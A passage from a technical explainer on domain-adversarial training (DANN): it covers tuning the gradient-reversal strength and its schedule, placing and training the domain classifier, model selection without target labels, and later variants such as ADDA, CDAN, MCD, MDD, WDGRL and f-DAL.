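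Other papers compare the joint distributions of features and labels, not just the features. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives examples in which the inputs align but the classifier still fails, then compares joint distributions for classes whose frequencies vary between domains. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows each domain to have classes that the other lacks and measures the difference between joint distributions with the chi-square divergence.

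A bound of this kind detects the failure in the first counterexample because the features match but the pairs of features and labels do not. But computing the bound requires target labels, and the chi-square method substitutes pseudo-labels, the network's own guesses. In the counterexample, a predictor trained on the source would give every target example the wrong pseudo-label. The joint distributions would appear to match, with a measured divergence of zero, even though the target error would be 100%.

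## How are the reversal strength and the other settings chosen?

The theory gives no value for the reversal strength $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network behaves like a source-only model. If it is too large, the feature extractor discards information that the label predictor needs, and accuracy falls in both domains.

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, measured both failures on simulated air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. A network learned to estimate each shower's energy from the signals at nine detector stations, then had to do the same in a target domain that differed in a known way. In one test, the target signals faded faster with distance. Values of $\lambda$ from about 0.04 to 0.09 worked well, and the best brought the predicted distribution of energies ten times closer to the true one. With weaker reversal,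 the network still processed target showers as if they followed the source's physics. When reversal was too strong, the predictions became less accurate and varied more between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

In another test, the domains differed only in how common each energy was. The source-only model was already as accurate as the detector noise allowed, so adaptation could not improve it. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the predicted distribution was about three times further from the true distribution. At 0.15 and above, training collapsed and errors on the source domain were ten times larger.

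The useful range of $\lambda$ also depended on the problem: 0.005 to 0.05 when only the shape of the signal pulses differed, and 0.005 to 0.02 when pulse shape and fading both differed. These values are far below 1, the final value in Ganin and Lempitsky's image experiments. The label loss is a likely reason. Kharuk's network minimises the squared error of an energy between 0 and 1. Once the typical error falls to 0.005, the gradient at the output is only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a domain classifier at chance. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one kind of label loss may therefore be far too large for another.

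### A schedule that starts at zero

Ganin and Lempitsky increased $\lambda$ during training according to

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is training progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At first the domain classifier has random weights, so reversing its gradient would mostly add noise to the features. Its own loss kept a fixed weight of 1, so that it trained at full speed from the start. Ganin and colleagues point out that one could instead apply $\lambda_p$ to both parts and divide the classifier's learning rate by $\lambda_p$, although this division is impossible at $p = 0$. *ALIGN* (2026), a method for speech prostheses, uses two separate numbers, a constant weight for the domain classifier and a varying factor that further scales the gradient reaching the features.

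Ganin and Lempitsky did not tune this schedule, but it is still in use. *Domain Generalization with Quantum Enhancement for Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses it unchanged, and Kharuk multiplies it by a maximum value and tunes only that value. Cheung, Savine and colleagues tried it alongside constant and linear schedules in *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) and chose $\lambda = p^2$. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned the steepness, which is 10 in the original exponent, in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026), trying 1, 5, 10 and 20.

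| Progress $p$ | Original schedule | Steepness 1 | Steepness 20 | $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original schedule stays close to 1 for most of training, while a $p^2$ schedule applies most of the reversal in the second half. With a steepness of 1, the original formula reaches only about 0.46 by the end of training, so changing the steepness can also change the final strength.

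The learning rate matters too, because the reversed gradient moves the features in proportion to $\lambda$ times the learning rate. Ganin and Lempitsky lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.0017 over the run, using $0.01/(1+10p)^{0.75}$. With their schedules, the product of $\lambda$ and the learning rate peaks about a fifth of the way through training and falls to about half that value by the end.

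### Where to attach the adversary

The domain classifier is usually attached to a late layer, just before the label predictor. For photographs of office objects, Ganin and Lempitsky attached it to a narrow layer of 256 units near the top of a pretrained network. They suggest choosing the layer by comparing the average source and target features, as Tzeng and colleagues did. In networks that output images, the domain classifier's input is often the average of each feature channel. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses this approach at the narrowest layer of the last stage of a network that reconstructs brain scans.

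In *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Ciga, Chen and Martel (2019) argue that a single domain classifier at the end of a very deep network is not enough. Its gradient may be too weak by the time it reaches the early layers, and if those layers keep domain information, the later ones have to use capacity to remove it. They instead put a small domain classifier after every block of layers. This made little difference on small digit networks adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M. On chest X-rays from two hospitals, using a network with 116 million parameters, ordinary DANN failed to converge in one direction, while the version with many classifiers raised accuracy from 73.7% to 80.9%. In the other direction, it scored 1.4 points lower than DANN, but this is a difference of only two images in a test set of 138.

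Kharuk found a case where an adversary on an early layer does harm. A domain classifier that receives one station at a time has no information about how far the station is from the shower. If signals fade faster in the target domain, the same signal corresponds to different energies in the two domains, and the classifier pushes the network to erase this difference. A classifier on the summary of all nine stations still lets the network use the pattern across distances. When pulse shape and fading both differed, the best setting gave the station-level classifier zero weight, and letting that classifier alone shape the station features made the error three times larger. The station-level classifier was more useful when pulse shape was the only physical difference. The adversary should therefore take its input from a layer that contains enough context to separate irrelevant differences from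 relevant ones.

### The size and training of the adversary

Ganin and Lempitsky describe a domain classifier that would meet the requirement of the 2010 theorem. It has two copies of the label predictor side by side and a small network on top that checks whether their outputs differ. In practice, they and most others use one or two ordinary hidden layers instead.

The adversary can also have its own learning rate. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to predict gender from the features of a network that outlines parts of face images. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the adversary and 0.0001 for the feature extractor. Adversarial training did not narrow the gap between groups in that comparison, so these rates are only an example.

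The choice of optimiser affected Kharuk's results more clearly. The error on the target was three times larger with Adam than with gradient descent with momentum, which is consistent with the instability Acuna and colleagues saw. Kharuk attributes this to Adam rescaling each parameter's gradient separately, which amplifies the conflict between the label gradient and the reversed gradient.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from outliers. One unusual example can produce a very large gradient in the adversary, which the reversal layer passes to the features. In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) clipped gradients at 0.1 for this reason when removing speaker identity from the text features of a speech synthesiser. Cheung and colleagues capped the length of the gradient at 1. Capping the length of the whole gradient shortens the step without changing the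 balance between the two losses. Capping only the reversed gradient weakens the adversary.

| Source | Adversary reads | Hidden layers | $\lambda$ | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganin and Lempitsky, office objects | 256 features near the top | 1024 and 1024 units | 0 to 1 | momentum |
| Ciga and colleagues | channel averages after every block | 1/16 as many units as channels | 1 | momentum |
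| Jung and Kim | 256 text features | 256 units | 1 | Adam |
| Kharuk | summary of 32 features | 32 units | 0 to between 0.005 and 0.09 | momentum |
| Parikh and colleagues | channel averages of the encoder | 256 and 128 units | rises from 0 | AdamW |

Batches usually contain equal numbers of source and target examples, but the source examples in the domain loss can differ from those in the label loss. Kharuk trained the energy estimate on showers with all energies equally common, and used a second simulated set for the domain classifier, with energies that followed the best available guess about the target. A good guess removes most of the difference in label frequencies that adversarial training would otherwise push the network to hide.

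### Choosing without target labels

All these settings would be easy to choose by trying several values and comparing accuracy on the target, but that requires target labels. Many published results use the labels anyway. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the reported accuracy of every method it compares against is the best one according to the target labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes the question as unresolved and cites work that labelled 300 target examples just for choosing settings. At an accuracy near 80%, 300 examples give a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to separate two similar values of $\lambda$.

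For their experiments with shallow networks, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation, adapted from earlier work. For each candidate setting, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the source examples and 10% of the target examples for validation.
2. Train a DANN on the remaining labelled source and unlabelled target examples.
3. Use this network to label the target training examples.
4. Train a second DANN in the opposite direction, with the self-labelled target examples as its source and the source examples, without their labels, as its target.
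5. Test the second network on the source examples set aside in step 1, whose true labels are known.

The procedure selects the setting with the lowest error in step 5. If the first network labels the target badly, the second one learns from bad labels and should do badly on the source. Ganin and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 1 on the Amazon reviews, and the procedure selected about 0.31 most often. With two sizes of hidden layer, this took 36 training runs for each pair of product categories. They thought such a search would take too much computation for their deep networks.

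Reverse validation can also give a perfect score to a useless network. In the first counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, the network matches the features of the two domains the wrong way round and mislabels every target example. A second network that matches them in the same way reverses the mistake and labels every source example correctly. Ganin and colleagues found that starting the second network from the first one's weights improves accuracy, but this also increases the risk. The first network already fits the labels it produced, so the second may hardly change, and step 5 then measures little more than ordinary source error.

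### Why the authors' informal guide can mislead

For deep networks, Ganin and Lempitsky suggested watching the source test error and the domain classifier's error instead. In their experiments, adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the domain error was high. These errors correspond to the two parts of the theoretical bound that training can reduce. But they do not account for the best joint error, and a high domain error may only mean that the domain classifier is weak.

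In Kharuk's experiments, the domain loss settled at $\ln 2$, the value for guessing, whether or not adaptation had worked. Kharuk then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier to predict the domain. This classifier was right 83% of the time without adaptation and 94% of the time after the most successful adaptation. For the network to estimate the energy correctly in both domains, its features had to encode how fast the signal faded, which also identifies the domain. The original domain classifier was evidently far from its optimum, since a linear one did much better on the same features.

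Choosing the settings by source error alone is no safer. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned every setting on source data only, and their DANN was on average 8.2 points less accurate at recognising emotions than the unadapted model over twelve transfers between languages. Another adversarial method tuned in the same way gained 5.0 points, so the selection rule cannot fully explain the drop.

### Newer selection rules

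One family of rules estimates the target error from source examples. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues) weights each source validation example by how much more common its features are in the target domain than in the source. If the domains are equally represented, the weight is $D/(1-D)$, where $D$ is a domain classifier's probability that the example comes from the target. A correction reduces the random error that large weights cause. The estimate assumes covariate shift in the features, so it fails in Zhao's counterexample, where all the weights are 1 and the estimated target error is zero.

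Other rules use only the models' predictions on the target. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses two of them. InfoMax favours a model whose predictions are individually confident and together cover all the classes, so it can select a model that is confidently wrong. Ensemble-based validation averages the predictions of all candidate models and picks the model whose predictions are closest to that average. It can choose badly when most candidates make the same mistakes.

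Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, combined thirteen such rules. Each rule picks one saved model from every adaptation algorithm, the averaged predictions of these picks give a provisional label for every target image, and the model that agrees best with the provisional labels wins. The candidates came from ten algorithms with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Over seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays, the average target accuracies were:

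| How the model was chosen | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the target labels | 90.8% |
| Combined agreement | 84.5% |
| Best single rule (a variant of You and colleagues' method) | 81.5% |
| Lowest source error | 80.7% |

The best single rule beat plain source error by less than a point. Part of the remaining gap is luck, because using the labels to choose the highest of more than a thousand scores favors scores that are high partly by chance.

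The first step in Kharuk's rule is to decide whether to adapt at all, by training a network to reconstruct source events and testing it on target events. The reconstruction error was about 20 times higher on target events than on source events when the physics or pulse shape differed, but no higher when only the energies differed. The next step is to train the model several times at each $\lambda$ and discard any $\lambda$ at which more than 30% of runs have a source error more than three times that of the unadapted model. The last step is to measure, for each remaining $\lambda$, how much the predicted target distributions differ between runs with different random starting weights.

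This spread is close to zero for a tiny $\lambda$, because adaptation has almost no effect. As $\lambda$ increases, the spread rises when adaptation begins to act, falls to a minimum where the runs agree again, and rises once more as training becomes unstable. Kharuk chooses the $\lambda$ at the minimum between the two rises. In every case studied, the resulting error was within 25% of the best achievable.

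The evidence comes from one simulated detector, and the rule requires several runs for each of many values of $\lambda$. For classification, it would be safer to compare the runs' predictions on each example. In Zhao's counterexample, a correct network and a completely wrong one both give label 1 to half of the target examples, so their predicted distributions are identical.

### What to watch during training

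The source validation loss should stay close to that of a source-only model. If it rises sharply as $\lambda$ grows, the reversal is too strong or the learning rate is too high.

With the original schedule, the domain loss should first fall below 0.69, while $\lambda$ is small, and then climb back. If it never falls, the domain classifier may be too small or learning too slowly to give the feature extractor a useful signal. If it stays near zero, the features still reveal the domain, and the reversed gradient may have become too weak to change them. Large swings around 0.69 suggest that the feature extractor and domain classifier keep reacting to each other without settling. A steady value near 0.69 is ambiguous, but training a new classifier on the frozen features will at least show whether the domain can still be predicted from them.

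It also helps to plot how often the model predicts each label on the target, which requires no target labels. If these frequencies move towards the source frequencies as $\lambda$ grows, the adversary may be erasing a real difference between the domains. Kharuk saw this with the predicted energies. Repeating the run with a few random seeds shows whether the result depends on the starting weights.

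Benchmark data includes target labels, so researchers also need to check that these labels do not reach the label predictor by accident. During development, Cheung and colleagues found gradients flowing unintentionally between the two branches, and ran two tests after fixing the problem. They replaced all the target labels with zeros and confirmed that the label predictor did not learn to classify target images from them. They also trained on target examples alone, which should give a label loss of zero and, with two classes, an accuracy near 50%.

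## How have later domain-adaptation methods changed the scheme?

Tuning λ cannot fix weaknesses in DANN's design. For example, the domain classifier receives features but no class information, so it does equally badly whether the features of target cats match those of source cats or source dogs. From 2017 on, researchers changed the feature extractor, the adversary and the distance that the adversary measures. *A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (2020) puts two of the resulting methods, ADDA and CDAN, in the same family as DANN.

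### Separate feature extractors, trained in stages

DANN passes source and target images through the same feature extractor. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, argue that this can make training harder, because one set of weights has to handle two kinds of image. Their method, ADDA, gives each domain its own extractor:

1. Train a source extractor $G_S$ and a label predictor on the labelled source images, as for any classifier.
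2. Copy the weights of $G_S$ into a target extractor $G_T$ and freeze $G_S$. Train a domain classifier $D$ to separate the source features from the target features, and train $G_T$ to make its features look like source features.
3. To classify a target image, pass it through $G_T$ and the label predictor from step 1.

In step 2 the domain classifier minimises the usual domain loss. If $D$ is its predicted probability of "target", the target extractor minimises

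$$L_{G_T} = -\mathbb{E}_T\log\big(1-D(G_T(x))\big).$$

ADDA trains its feature extractor with swapped domain labels, so it needs no gradient reversal layer. Swapping the labels suits ADDA because the source features stay fixed, like the real images in a GAN. Tzeng and colleagues warn that the same loss leads to oscillation when the source and target feature distributions both change.

In DANN, the label loss acts on the shared extractor throughout training. Step 2 of ADDA uses no labels, so only the copied weights connect the target classes to the source classes. One experiment used colour photographs of 19 kinds of indoor object as the source and depth images as the target. Adaptation raised overall accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, and accuracy on counters from 2.9% to 44.7%. But three classes that had no correct predictions before adaptation still had none afterwards. In this experiment, ADDA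 helped only where the copied weights already matched some target images to the right class.

### Giving the adversary the predicted class

Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, a survey, name misaligned classes as the main technical challenge for adversarial adaptation. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, addressed it with the conditional domain adversarial network, or CDAN. The overall objective is still $L_y - \lambda L_d$, but the domain classifier's input changes from the feature vector $f$ to the outer product

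$$f \otimes g,$$

where $g$ is the label predictor's vector of class probabilities. The outer product is a table of every feature multiplied by every class probability. If the predictor is certain that an image shows a cat, the cat column contains $f$ and every other column contains zeros. The domain classifier can therefore apply a different rule to each predicted class.

For example, suppose the network has two features. The label predictor uses only the first, which is $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs in both domains. The second feature depends on the domain.

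| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Dog | $(-1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |

The product $f_1 f_2$ is $1$ for every source example and $-1$ for every target example, so a domain classifier that receives only the features can use it as a score for "source". For a target cat at $(1,-1)$, the gradient of this score is $(-1, 1)$, which pushes equally hard to lower the first feature and to raise the second. Raising the second alone leads to the source cats at $(1,1)$, while lowering the first alone leads to the source dogs at $(-1,-1)$. The label loss doesn't directly determine which of these happens, because the target cat has no label.

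With the outer product, the domain classifier can use the score $f_2\,(g_{cat} - g_{dog})$, which also separates the domains perfectly. The score's gradient with respect to the second feature is close to 1 for a target cat. The first feature affects this score only through the prediction, which barely changes when the predictor is confident. Training therefore moves the target cat towards the source cats.

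This only works if the prediction is right. If the predictor confidently labels a target cat as a dog, the adversary pushes it towards the source dogs. Long and colleagues reduce the influence of doubtful examples by weighting each one in the domain loss by

$$w = 1 + e^{-H(g)}, \qquad H(g) = -\sum_c g_c\log g_c .$$

A completely certain prediction gets a weight of 2, and one spread evenly over 31 classes gets 1.03. The entropy $H$ measures only the prediction's uncertainty, so a wrong prediction made with complete certainty also gets a weight of 2.

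A simpler design would concatenate $f$ and $g$. The average of the concatenated vectors contains only the average features and the average prediction, whereas the average of the outer products contains each class's average features, weighted by the class's frequency. (The paper's formula omits the weighting.) Concatenation worked poorly in the two transfers where Long and colleagues tried it. Because of the frequency weighting, CDAN's adversary can also detect label shift, so CDAN shares DANN's tendency to erase real differences in class frequency.

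The outer product can be large. With 256 features and 31 classes, it has 7,936 entries. Above 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues replace it with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(R_f f)\odot(R_g g),$$

where $R_f$ and $R_g$ are fixed random matrices with $d$ rows and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This shorter vector preserves inner products on average. On Office-31, a set of office-object photographs from three sources, the full product gave 87.7% accuracy and the two random versions gave 87.0% and 86.4%.

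CDAN can use a gradient reversal layer between the outer product and the domain classifier. The reversed gradient then reaches the label predictor as well as the feature extractor, whereas DANN's label predictor receives only the gradient of the label loss.

### Using label predictors as the adversary

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed the domain classifier altogether. Two label predictors with different starting weights receive the same features. Both learn the source labels, so they agree near source examples, but they may disagree on a target example that resembles no source example. For $K$ classes, the discrepancy between their predicted probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

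$$d(p_1,p_2)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_{1k}-p_{2k}|.$$

If one predictor gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.6. Training repeats three steps:

- Step A trains the feature extractor and both predictors on the source labels.
- Step B freezes the extractor and trains the predictors to disagree on target examples while staying accurate on the source.
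- Step C freezes the predictors and trains the extractor, two to four times per batch, to make them agree on target examples.

This method follows the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues more closely than DANN does. The divergence in the theorem compares how often two label predictors disagree in each domain. If both predictors are accurate on the source, they rarely disagree there, so the divergence is about twice their largest possible disagreement on the target. Step B trains the two predictors to disagree as much as possible on the target, and step C trains the feature extractor to reduce that disagreement.

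The target features also only have to lie where the predictors agree, rather than match the source features' distribution. This fits the argument of Johansson and colleagues that covering the target matters more than matching its proportions. For one large dataset, however, Saito and colleagues added a loss that spreads target predictions evenly over the classes, which assumes that the classes are roughly equally common in the target data.

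Their appendix replaces the alternating steps with a gradient reversal layer. Training uses gradient descent on the label loss minus the discrepancy, so the predictors increase the discrepancy, while the layer reverses the discrepancy's gradient so that the extractor reduces it. The minus sign is correct here because the adversary has to raise the discrepancy, whereas a domain classifier has to lower its loss. In tests on labelling every pixel of real street scenes, the one-step version scored about the same as the alternating version when the source images came from a video game (39.9 against 39.7), but lower with another synthetic source (34.8 against 37.3). *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Kim and Wang, 2021) extended the method to any number of predictors.

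Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, wanted an adversary that was easier to optimise. The divergence in the 2010 theorem requires a search over pairs of predictors, and the pair that maximises it may have little to do with the predictor in use. Zhang and colleagues define a measure called the margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), which keeps the label predictor $h$ fixed and requires a search only for a second predictor $h'$ that agrees with $h$ on the source and disagrees with it on the target. They prove an upper bound on the target error that uses MDD.

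In practice, let $q(f)$ be the probability that $h'$ gives to the label chosen by $h$. The adversary maximises

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_S\log q(f) + \mathbb{E}_T\log\big(1-q(f)\big).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this objective has the same form as an ordinary domain classifier's, with $q$ as the probability of "source". A larger $\gamma$ requires a wider margin between the chosen label and the others. If the features of the two domains match perfectly, the best value of $q$ is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.8 for $\gamma = 4$. On Office-31, accuracy rose from 87.6% at $\gamma = 1$ to 88.9% at $\gamma = 4$, then fell to 88.6% at $\gamma = 6$. Zhang and colleagues expected larger values to help in theory but cause exploding gradients in practice.

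MDD uses a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and $h'$. The adversary's loss depends on $h$ only through its predicted label, which is discrete and so has no useful derivative. The loss therefore trains $h'$ and the feature extractor, while $h$ learns only from the source labels.

### Other measures of distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the features no gradient until the two distributions overlap. In *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) replace it with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a feature is always 0 in the source and its target value moves from 1 to 0.01, this distance also falls from 1 to 0.01, so the features receive a useful gradient throughout.

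The adversary is a critic $c$, a network that gives each feature vector a score instead of a probability. The distance equals

$$W(S,T)=\sup_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_S[c(f)]-\mathbb{E}_T[c(f)],$$

where the critic's score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Without this limit, the critic could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up its scores. Shen and colleagues enforce the limit approximately by adding the penalty $(\|\nabla c\|-1)^2$ at source features, at target features and at random points on the lines between them. The critic takes several steps for each step of the feature extractor, so that its estimate is accurate before the features change. The penalty applies only to the critic's updates.

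The "GRL" in WDGRL stands for "guided representation learning", not "gradient reversal layer", and the algorithm alternates its updates instead of using such a layer. It also compares the domains without regard to class, so it can still match cats in one domain to dogs in the other, even with better gradients.

Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, combined a choice of distance with an adversary for each class. Their method, f-DAL, uses f-divergences, which average a convex function $\phi$ of the ratio between the two densities:

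$$D_\phi(S\,\|\,T)=\mathbb{E}_T\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{p_S(f)}{p_T(f)}\right)\right],\qquad \phi(1)=0.$$

The table gives four of these divergences for a feature that is on for 80% of source examples and 20% of target examples, and for two distributions that do not overlap.

| Divergence | $\phi(x)$ | 80% against 20% | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 0.60 | 1 |
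| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | $x\log x-(x+1)\log\tfrac{1+x}{2}$ | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| Kullback–Leibler | $x\log x$ | 0.83 | infinite |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(x-1)^2$ | 2.25 | infinite |

An adversary can estimate any of them from samples. For every scoring function $t(f)$,

$$D_\phi(S\,\|\,T)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_S[t(f)]-\mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(t(f))], \qquad \phi^*(t)=\sup_x\,\big(xt-\phi(x)\big),$$

so the adversary raises the right side and the feature extractor lowers it. For the Pearson divergence, $\phi^*(t)=t^2/4+t$. The best scores in the 80/20 example are 6 when the feature is on and $-1.5$ when it is off. The source average is then 4.5 and the target average of $\phi^*$ is 2.25, and their difference is the 2.25 in the table.

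The adversary in f-DAL has the same architecture as the label predictor, with one output for each class. Only the output for the predicted class enters the loss, so each class effectively has its own domain classifier. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the objective reduces to DANN's if the label predictor assigns every example to the same class. Acuna and colleagues conclude that DANN leaves out the label predictor's contribution, and that MDD does better mainly because it includes that contribution. MDD corresponds to a Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted by $\gamma$. On Office-31, the unweighted version scored 88.8% and MDD with the best $\gamma$ scored 88.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Pearson version did slightly better, at 89.2%.

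The comparison with DANN is less reliable. The same table gives DANN a score of 82.2%, but every result behind that score matches those Long and colleagues had published years earlier. The gap of more than six points therefore probably includes improvements in the training recipe. When Acuna's group later tuned DANN carefully on VisDA-2017, f-DAL was only 1.2 points ahead before the change of optimiser.

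None of these methods rules out the first failure that Zhao and colleagues constructed. CDAN, maximum classifier discrepancy, MDD, f-DAL and the chi-square method with its pseudo-labels compare only the features and the predictions computed from them, so they cannot detect a problem when the features match. Acuna and colleagues explicitly assume that the lowest joint error achievable on the learned features is small.

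### Smoothing only the label loss

Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, changed how the network trains rather than what the adversary measures. They started from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Of two solutions with zero loss, it favours the one around which the loss curves upwards less. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, moving a weight by 0.05 raises the loss to 0.125 at the sharper solution and to about 0.001 at the flatter one.

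Each step first moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

Sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$, then uses that gradient to update $\theta$. Applying this to the whole domain-adversarial loss did not help much, so Rangwani and colleagues apply it only to the label loss and leave the domain loss unchanged. Their default method is CDAN with a gradient reversal layer, and the change requires one extra gradient computation per step.

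"A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training" found that smoothing the adversary's loss lowers target accuracy, and that more smoothing lowers it further. The smoothed domain classifier separated the domains less accurately, so it gave a worse estimate of the distance that the features were supposed to reduce.

Rangwani and colleagues measured the label loss's largest curvature in any direction. In one transfer between infographics and clip art, this curvature grew during ordinary training while target accuracy fell. With the smoothed label loss, curvature stayed low and accuracy held steady. Adam also reached sharper solutions than stochastic gradient descent and had higher target errors, which may help explain the trouble Kharuk and Acuna's group had with Adam. Rangwani and colleagues conjecture that smoothness is linked to stable adversarial training. The experiments that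 smooth one loss at a time support this better than the comparison of optimisers, since Adam and gradient descent differ in many other ways.

### More than two domains

A domain classifier can have more than two outputs. With $N$ domains in equal proportions, it predicts one of $N$ domain labels, and a gradient reversal layer works exactly as before. The loss at chance level rises from $\ln 2$ to $\ln N$, which is about 2.48 for the twelve datasets in the audio detector of Liang and colleagues. For a perfect domain classifier, the loss is

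$$L_d^*=\ln N-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,$$

so the features are domain-invariant only if all $N$ distributions are identical. This becomes harder to achieve without losing information as the number of domains grows, especially if their label frequencies differ.

Some methods split the alignment among several networks. *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains $N+1$ subnetworks for $N$ source domains. Each aligns different source data with the target, using an adversary that takes CDAN's outer product as input.

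Domain generalisation uses no target data, not even unlabelled examples. The adversary learns to tell the source domains apart, in the hope that features which hide those differences will also work on a new domain. The upper bound on the target error gives this weak support, because it includes the distance between source and target, which can't be measured without target examples. For example, if scans from the training hospitals differ only in brightness, adversarial training will remove brightness from the features. It does not penalise differences in resolution, which may be how the next hospital's scans differ.

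One advantage of domain generalisation over unsupervised adaptation is that every training domain has labels, so the adversary can receive the true class instead of a predicted one. It can then detect when cats in one training domain have been matched with dogs in another, and the designer can correct exactly for differences in label frequency between those domains.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models*, use federated learning to train a large general-purpose forecasting model from scratch on data from many domains. Several organisations, called clients, each train on their own data and send model weights to a central server, which combines them. Each client's data may come from several sub-domains, such as devices in different places.

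On each client, an encoder processes a time series in short pieces, and the average of its outputs gives a summary vector. A gradient reversal layer passes this vector to a classifier that predicts the sub-domain. The client minimises

$$L=L_{task}+\lambda_{dom}L_{dom}+\lambda_{align}\,\|\bar p-p^g\|^2,$$

where $L_{task}$ is the forecasting loss, $\bar p$ is the client's summary vector and $p^g$ is the average summary over all clients. The layer also multiplies the gradient by its own $-\lambda$. The strength of the reversal is therefore the product of $\lambda$ and $\lambda_{dom}$. Only the encoder and the summary vectors go to the server, so the sub-domain classifier stays with the client.

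The server trains another classifier to predict which client a summary vector came from, but it uses this classifier to weight the clients, not to train the encoder. Client $k$ gets the score $s_k=-\alpha\ell_k-\beta\delta_k$, where $\ell_k$ is the classifier's loss on its summary vector and $\delta_k$ is the distance to the average summary. A softmax of the scores gives the weights. The stated aim is to stop clients with very distinctive data from dominating the shared encoder. As printed, the formula does the opposite, because a distinctive client has a low loss $\ell_k$ and so a high score. With $\alpha=1$ and two clients at equal distances, a client with a loss of 0.1 gets 87% of the weight and one with a loss of 2 gets 13%. Changing the sign in front of $\alpha\ell_k$ would make the formula match the description.

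The complete system had the lowest error on 12 of 16 measures across eight forecasting datasets, and it usually beat the same kind of training on pooled data. Chen and colleagues changed the alignment loss and the client weighting at the same time, so these scores do not show how much the reversal layer contributes.

### Which designs remain in use

Image classification methods still use CDAN's combination of features and predictions. *IDAL* (2025), a method for natural images, builds its domain classifier on it. Many applications from 2026 use DANN's plain domain classifier instead, including Kharuk's work on air showers and Cheung and colleagues' work on cancer images. One reason is that adversaries like those of CDAN and MDD need a predicted class, but Kharuk's network predicts an energy and the federated model predicts future values.

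Work with large pretrained models also tends to use simple adversaries. The 2026 system for autism screening adds a plain two-way site classifier with gradient reversal to a multimodal language model. Easley and Farquhar also attached a plain classifier to a language model, though they trained it in alternating phases. Rangwani and colleagues, by contrast, combined CDAN with a Vision Transformer, a large image model. Smoothing the label loss raised the combination's average accuracy by 3.1%.

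## How much accuracy does it gain on a new domain?

The measured effect of DANN on target accuracy ranges from a gain of 36 percentage points on MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) to a loss of 14 points on slides of human tissue from a new hospital. Both figures come from large comparisons published in 2021, in which each method was tuned separately.

A gain is easier to judge next to two other accuracies: that of the source-only model, and that of the same network trained on labelled target data, which is roughly the best that adaptation could achieve. The share of the gap between them that adaptation closes is

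$$\frac{a_{\text{DANN}}-a_{\text{source-only}}}{a_{\text{target-trained}}-a_{\text{source-only}}}.$$

### The original image experiments

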